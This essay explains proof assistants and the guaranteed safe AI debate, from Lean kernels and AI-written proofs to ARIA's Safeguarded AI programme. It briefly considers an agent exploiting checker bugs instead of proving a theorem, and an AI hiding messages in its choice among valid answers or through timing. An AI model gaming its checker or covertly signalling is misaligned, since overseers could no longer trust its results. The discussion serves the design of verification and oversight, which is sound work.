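A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Examples include Rocq and Lean, which Cedar's developers used. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that people have formalised, from the four-colour theorem to the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions.

Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

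```
theorem even_add (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, which is that if two whole numbers a and b are each twice some number, then a + b is too. The rest is the proof. The `obtain` lines name the two halves k and m, so that a = 2k and b = 2m. The last line gives k + m as half of the sum. Substituting for a and b gives 2k + 2m, which equals 2(k + m) by the distributive law, `Nat.mul_add`.

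Lean expands this text into a chain of elementary steps. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. If the last line used k × m instead, a step would fail and Lean would reject the proof. A bug outside the kernel can make Lean reject a valid proof, but Lean will accept an invalid one only if the kernel, or the computer running it, is faulty.

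Checking a proof is much easier than finding one because the proof already contains the ideas. When factoring 8,051, for example, someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to discover that 83 is a factor. Given the answer, 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication.

The kernel's result depends only on the proof, not on whether a mathematician, a language model or a random-number generator wrote it, so the model can be as general and opaque as its developers like. The daily transfer cap is secure for the same reason, but it covers only payments, while the kernel's rules apply to anything people can state precisely. No program can settle every mathematical question, but the kernel only has to check proofs that someone has found, so the user's risk is getting no proof.

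### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

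The statement, by contrast, is short. In ordinary notation it is

for every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

where ζ is a function that encodes the primes and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have one everywhere. The formal version was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Nobody had to trust the model to word the theorem it was proving.

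A day after the release, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

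*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the last check took 28 minutes with one checker on 80 processor threads, and 3 minutes and 15 seconds with another, con-leche, on 64. Large proofs still need powerful computers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. The mathematician who writes the Xena Project blog ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

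Using several checkers guards against errors in any one of them. The kernel flaw that Lean's developers fixed in July was one of several. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during the year, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted, but wrote the checker con-leche partly in response to this worry. It comes with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

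None of this explains why the hypothesis is true, but someone who only needs to know that the theorem holds can already rely on it. The Lean community looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, which matter a great deal to mathematicians.

### Proofs about working software

The same kind of proof-checking kernel can check a theorem about a program, such as "this program never crashes". The main obstacle used to be labour. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, a figure cited in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project described there, announced on 22 October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

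The theorems came from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These tests, called fuzz harnesses, are small programs that pass huge numbers of generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that, for 239 of these harnesses, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this.

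The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Each program runs as a single thread. Most desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar end-to-end proof for an x86 Linux program.

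The proof also covers only what the harness does. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that nobody wrote a separate specification, so the harness defines correct behaviour. If a harness opens a document, reads it and closes it, the proof doesn't cover an application that tries to read the document after closing it. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the proof shows that decompression recovers the original data. But if a harness for an image decoder discards the picture, a decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would pass. *Pre-QED* warns that harnesses designed for testing may not suit verification.

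The comparison with seL4, "weeks instead of 20 person-years", is therefore less dramatic than it sounds. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. Some of the effort also went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Work on the proofs has continued, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) finished a proof that, on a common type of ARM processor, seL4 prevents applications from learning information without authorisation.

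Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is closer to seL4 in ambition. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of properties such as forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code of Signal's library. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules.

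Reviewers can concentrate on those 26,000 lines, as they can on seL4's list of assumptions. According to *Pre-QED*, the OSS-Fuzz proofs, which are typically 600,000 lines each, also need almost no review, as long as the proof checker and the computer running it work correctly.

### Mistakes in the formal statement

A kernel establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. With different letters, it is:

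```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right. `ℕ` in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and someone who tried and failed would eventually find the cause.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero by requiring all three numbers to be positive, but types one inequality the wrong way round:

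```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, x < 0 → 0 < y → 0 < z → n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

No number in `ℕ` is less than zero, so the statement is trivially true because there are no cases to check. Lean and every independent checker would accept a one-line proof of it. The airline gate that refused cabin changes failed in much the same way, by exactly enforcing a rule that didn't match the policy.

A paper's headline claim and its formal theorem differ often enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The Xena Project found that for about 38 (13%) of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and some of it may have been unfinished. Nobody had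 systematically compared the remaining statements with the papers, so the 13% is not an error rate for translation.

A smaller audit found a similar gap. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the website's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

Comparing a claim with its formal version gets harder when the claim depends on many definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already vetted the relevant part of Mathlib. The company Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to assess because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. When the Xena Project post appeared in November, its author had met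 nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The strongest evidence for the definitions was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, since wrong definitions would probably have made it false.

So the kernel can stay small, but the number of definitions people must check grows with the subject, as a rule set grows with the job. The definitions last longer than XCON's rules did, because a correct definition, such as that of a prime number, never needs revising, and everyone who uses the library can rely on it.

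Software specifications are less stable, and whoever writes them has to decide what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and choosing assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the OSS-Fuzz project supports their view. It could cover 123 libraries quickly because it reused existing tests as specifications. The email assistant's privacy policy has no existing specification to reuse.

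### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers also use automatic checkers to train models. Like penalties for breaking rules, training this way doesn't guarantee that later answers will be right, but it can make the model better at the task. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts that scored 1 more likely.

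In one common version, an attempt counts as better if its reward exceeds the average for that problem. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If the program marks all eight attempts wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

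Programs that compare answers are usually much cruder than proof kernels. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several such programs on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems. They also tested a reward model, a learned model that scores the quality of an answer.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based program | 89.9% | 0.3% |
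| Rule-based program that tolerates some formatting differences | 61.4% | 1.6% |
| Best rule-based program | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, lowest threshold | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, highest threshold | 37.6% | 18.1% |

The rules mostly erred by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as a set with its members in a different order. At low thresholds, the reward model accepted more of these answers but also accepted many wrong ones. At its highest threshold, it rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than the best rule-based program. The benchmark includes many problems chosen because their answers are hard to compare, so rule-based programs should do better on ordinary problems.

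Tao and colleagues' own method, HERO, uses both kinds of checker. The rule decides which of two ranges the reward falls in, and the reward model decides where in that range:

- rule rejects the answer: reward between −α and α
- rule accepts the answer: reward between 1 − β and 1 + β

If α and β are both 0.1, a rejected answer scores at most 0.1 and an accepted one at least 0.9, so a fluent wrong answer that the rule rejects can't outscore one it accepts. When the rule rejects all eight attempts at a problem, the reward model still ranks them, so the model being trained can still learn from them. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

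### Whether the skills carry over

Tao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check easily. In separate runs, they used 2,000 problems whose answers were hard to check. They then tested every version on both kinds of problem. These are the average scores:

| Training | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 |
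| Easily checked problems, rule only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easily checked problems, HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard-to-check problems, rule only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard-to-check problems, HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Training on the easily checked problems with the rule alone raised both scores by about 10 points, so in this experiment the skill carried over almost completely. This worked better than training on the hard-to-check problems, probably because a rule that rejects many correct answers gives a poor training signal. Training on those problems with the rule alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than before.

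The gains were smaller for a weaker model with 8 billion parameters. Training it on easily checked problems with the rule alone raised its score on the hard-to-check tests from 27.0 to 30.3, while training on the same problems with HERO raised it to 32.6. HERO did better when the model trained on hard-to-check problems, reaching 34.6. How much training on easily checked problems helps with hard-to-check ones therefore seems to depend on the model. Both models were very small by the standards of late 2026.

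The "hard to check" tests were mathematics and textbook problems that still had a correct answer on file, and another language model judged whether each response matched it. Tao and colleagues list extensions beyond mathematics as future work. Their results give some reason to expect that training on exact answers improves reasoning about problems whose answers are awkwardly worded. They are much weaker evidence that it improves judgments about whether an email is tactful or reveals someone's illness, because those questions may have no answer on file.

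## Extending guarantees to the physical and social world

A proof checker can confirm that a program never crashes because people can describe the program and the processor exactly. Nobody has an exact description of a busy street, a human cell or the people who read an email. Guaranteed safe AI, the most ambitious attempt to make verified checks general, is a proposal by a group of researchers to extend proofs to the effects that AI systems have on such things. Critics doubt that anyone can model the most serious dangers well enough, and the main funded programme has shifted its focus to software.

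### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build their proposal from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

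The email assistant's gate can check whether an address is on the approved list, because that is a fact about the action. It has no world model, so it can't check whether the recipient will act foolishly on the message. Checking consequences requires some account of what happens after the action.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest managing a data centre as one application. Suppose an AI system schedules computing jobs, and the specification requires that the room never exceed 50°C. The world model gives the heat each job adds. When the AI system proposes a schedule, the verifier tries to prove that the temperature stays within the limit, and the schedule runs only if the proof succeeds. The AI system can be a black box because the proof is about the schedule it proposes.

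Extending guarantees to the physical and social world makes sense only if an AI system's surroundings are easier to describe than the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave open how often the same is true outside games.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a simulator learned from data, a set of cause-and-effect relationships that experts have audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. A specification might cover one narrow danger or, at the other extreme, everything people could want in every context. Designers can mix these levels, for example by combining an exact model of a car's sensors with a looser one of pedestrians.

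Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss rare failures and can't cover conditions that don't exist yet. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, made an earlier, bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They call for computer hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they meet the required specifications. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. They argue that this is the only path to guaranteed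 control of very capable AI.

### Being right without being exact

A world model can be correct without predicting exactly what will happen. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. The shield for the robot on the icy grid relied on such a model.

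Suppose a data centre room is at 30°C and each extra job warms it by 1.5°C, but the engineers don't know how much warming each job causes.

| What the model says about each job | Jobs the verifier allows | Real temperature with that many jobs |
|---|---|---|
| It warms the room by exactly 1.2 degrees | 16 | 54°C |
| It warms the room by at most 1.6 degrees | 12 | 48°C |
| It warms the room by at most 2 degrees | 10 | 45°C |
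| It warms the room by at most 4 degrees | 5 | 37.5°C |
| It warms the room by at most 25 degrees | 0 | 30°C |

The model with the exact figure is wrong, so the verifier produces a valid proof that 16 jobs are safe, but the room overheats. The other four models are sound. The engineers might need months of measurements to justify the limit of 1.6 degrees, while they could perhaps get the limit of 4 degrees from the machines' power rating. But the 4-degree limit allows only 5 jobs, when the room could safely take 13. Nobody would dispute the limit of 25 degrees, but it rules out all the extra work.

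Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds in every case. A car's model might only limit a pedestrian's speed to 3 metres per second, in any direction. After ten seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 30 metres, and a car that had to avoid everywhere the pedestrian could reach in that time could hardly move on a busy street.

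The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The true figure may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which a proof inside the model can't do.

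### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Dickson argued that formal verification won't soon produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. One reason is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This established that the software wouldn't fail because of flaws in its own design, but not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

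Dickson also considers the threats too complex to model. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

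Even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about a million times as much.

These figures are strong evidence against the feasibility of exact prediction, but a sound overapproximation doesn't require it. The engineers in the data centre, for example, don't need to know the position of every air molecule. Dickson's argument is strongest where nobody knows a limit that is both true and tight enough to be useful, as with the effects of a chatbot's answers on society.

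Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and 2026 fit that expectation. Language models wrote millions of lines of proof about numbers and software, for which people already had precise definitions. That progress makes verification much easier, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate world model of an epidemic.

A reader who commented on Dickson's essay showed that the difficulty arises with software alone, well before biology is involved. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a proof that none of its ordinary requests will ever trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet would have to cover every system the program might reach, including undiscovered faults. All of this is software that could in principle be described exactly, yet the reader knew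 of no verification technique that could come close to proving it.

Omohundro responded in the same discussion by proposing to protect the server. Its owners can design it so that no message can break it, and they need to prove this only once because the proof holds for every sender. This makes the problem much smaller, but it protects only the systems that people have rebuilt this way. Another reader objected that a hostile AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

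### What a safe DNA synthesiser would have to prove

Dickson rejects the idea of a provably safe DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Another reader objected that Dickson was attacking a much broader claim than the proposal makes. Dalrymple and colleagues write at one point of machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", a guarantee that requires no simulation of a human body. Omohundro likewise says that he and Tegmark meant a gate that allows only sequences on a permitted list, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, rather than a machine that could judge any sequence.

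The complaint is only partly fair. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson was answering that passage. Tegmark and Omohundro had also written of designs "provably safe for humans", which suggests much more than a list. The proposals contain several different promises:

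| Promise | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The list | It refuses every harmless sequence that nobody has approved yet |
| The machine can't make certain known pathogens | A description of those pathogens | It doesn't cover new ones |
| No virus made from the sequence can enter a human cell | A model of how viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | It refuses useful gene therapies |
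| The risk of any harmful use is below a set limit | A model of how molecules cause disease | Nobody has such a model |

The approved list works like the email assistant's list of recipients, and an ordinary gate can enforce it. The hard part is making sure that nobody can tamper with the machine. The promise about cells comes from Ammann, and it shows how an overapproximation could replace the simulation that Dickson thinks necessary. A checker would compare each protein that the virus could make with each protein on the outside of human cells. If none of the virus's proteins could let it into a cell, it couldn't infect anyone, and the checker wouldn't need to work out how ill a patient would become.

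Ammann accepts that this check would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and that it is beyond current capabilities in several respects. The check also guarantees less than general safety, because a toxin can do harm without a virus. The proposal is easier to carry out when the promised guarantee is narrower, so readers need to know which guarantee a supporter has in mind before judging whether the proposal is feasible.

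### Ammann's reply

Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, though she doesn't claim that it offers complete safety or solves every problem with AI. She answers the critics with four ways to make the task smaller.

The specification can be written for one context. For an electricity grid, it may be enough to list the states that the grid must never enter, such as one with an overloaded line, and to treat good performance as a separate goal. Engineers then do not have to define harm in general or write down all human values, but they still have to identify every state that belongs on the list.

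The guarantee can cover a short period, after which the operator shuts the AI system down or switches it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A car that repeats its check every half second has to allow for the pedestrian moving at most 1.5 metres before the next check. But the car must always have a safe way to stop if that check fails. The black-box simplex design provides this by keeping a complete backup plan.

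A monitor can test the world model while the system runs. If the model predicts that a job will warm the room by at most 4°C and the job warms it by 4.3°C, the model is wrong. The monitor can then switch control to a simple backup before the room reaches 50°C. This works when a small error appears before a serious one, but it would be of little use if the first sign of a faulty model were the release of a dangerous virus.

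The verifier can also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. This protects against an AI system that hides a message in its choice among good answers. If 1,024 schedules all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A problem such as finding the prime factors of 8,051 has only one solution, so the system can either give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Ammann would also accept a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

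Another reader pointed out that a system could still send signals through the time or energy it takes to answer. The requirement also excludes much ordinary work, since there are many acceptable ways to write an email. A designer can sometimes make the answer unique by adding a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the schedule that comes first in alphabetical order. The system must then prove that no acceptable schedule comes earlier, which may be much harder than proving that its own schedule is safe.

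### How much useful work fits

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds does not oppose formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software, and declined an offer to co-author the 2024 proposal.

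Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then dispute the assumptions, and a monitor can test some of them. That is a real advantage over leaving assumptions buried in training data, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

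In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters choose closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when they discuss feasibility, but talk about the dangers of very capable general AI when they explain why the work matters. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" but a weaker criticism of the design, because the proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong.

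Ammann largely agrees about the domains. She thinks the approach best suits areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She expects generality to come from the process of building these systems. Each system would be narrow, but engineers could use the same tools to build many for different jobs.

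A language model can take on a new task at once, but under Ammann's plan people would first have to write and check a model and a specification for it. AI can draft both, but she wants people to be able to audit them, so the speed of that review limits how quickly the approach can spread.

Another reader asked what share of economically valuable work could be specified this way, and nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. The same reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since Ammann had said that the approach was meant for AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology. Building on Ammann's limit of one bit per use, one reader suggested that people might be safe from manipulation by any message shorter than some number of bits, in which case an operator could limit how often they consult the system. That reader admitted that nobody knows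 the number. A system restricted to a few bits also couldn't write a letter or explain a diagnosis.

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant thought this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old and several projects had recently received funding, many from a British government agency.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

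That agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs the main funded attempt, a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed and first directed the programme, and Ammann later took over. It started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Under the original plan, some teams would build tools for writing models and proofs, others would train AI systems to use the tools, and others would apply the results to physical systems. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs.

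In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the planned work on training AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He also believed the selection process would probably have ended without funding any team.

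ARIA then dropped its planned second call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), published in May, gives two reasons for the change. AI was progressing rapidly, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. ARIA adds that it had designed the physical demonstrations to show a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed the most dangerous models might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

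Cybersecurity also had practical advantages. Dalrymple noted that teams get feedback much faster in information technology, which matters if AI is going to change society soon. In an earlier American military programme, attackers had failed to defeat formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The obstacle then was the labour of writing proofs, which AI can now reduce.

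ARIA's stated reasons do not include world models proving too hard. It cancelled the second round of physical applications before any team had tried and failed, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's objections, but it doesn't answer them either. The programme moved towards the area where exact descriptions already exist, which meant giving up much of the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds had asked for. ARIA is also explaining its own decision, so its account is not an independent judgement of what is feasible.

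Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Engineers can specify which messages may pass without modelling the power station behind the firewall. A proof could rule out a break-in through the firewall's own code, but it wouldn't show that the station's operators or control software will do the right thing, which is a very different task.

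In the thesis, Ammann treats physical systems such as energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, for when the tools are ready. For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Two consistent models of an epidemic can still make opposite predictions, so this would be a much weaker assurance than the one Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024.

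Tegmark has also turned to software. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he reported that AI systems could write code together with a proof of its correctness for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. Those rates are probably out of date, because AI systems produced machine-checked proofs about working software later in 2026. Such proofs support the verifier part of the proposal and suggest that ARIA's new focus is realistic.

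ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. No results from these teams seem to have appeared by early December.

The first round of physical projects is continuing to its planned end. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH is working on the supply of medicines. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and begun to develop systems with industrial partners. ARIA doesn't report that any of these systems is yet running with a proven guarantee. If one does, the guarantee will depend on how well the models allow for late lorries, failed batches and sudden changes in what doctors prescribe.
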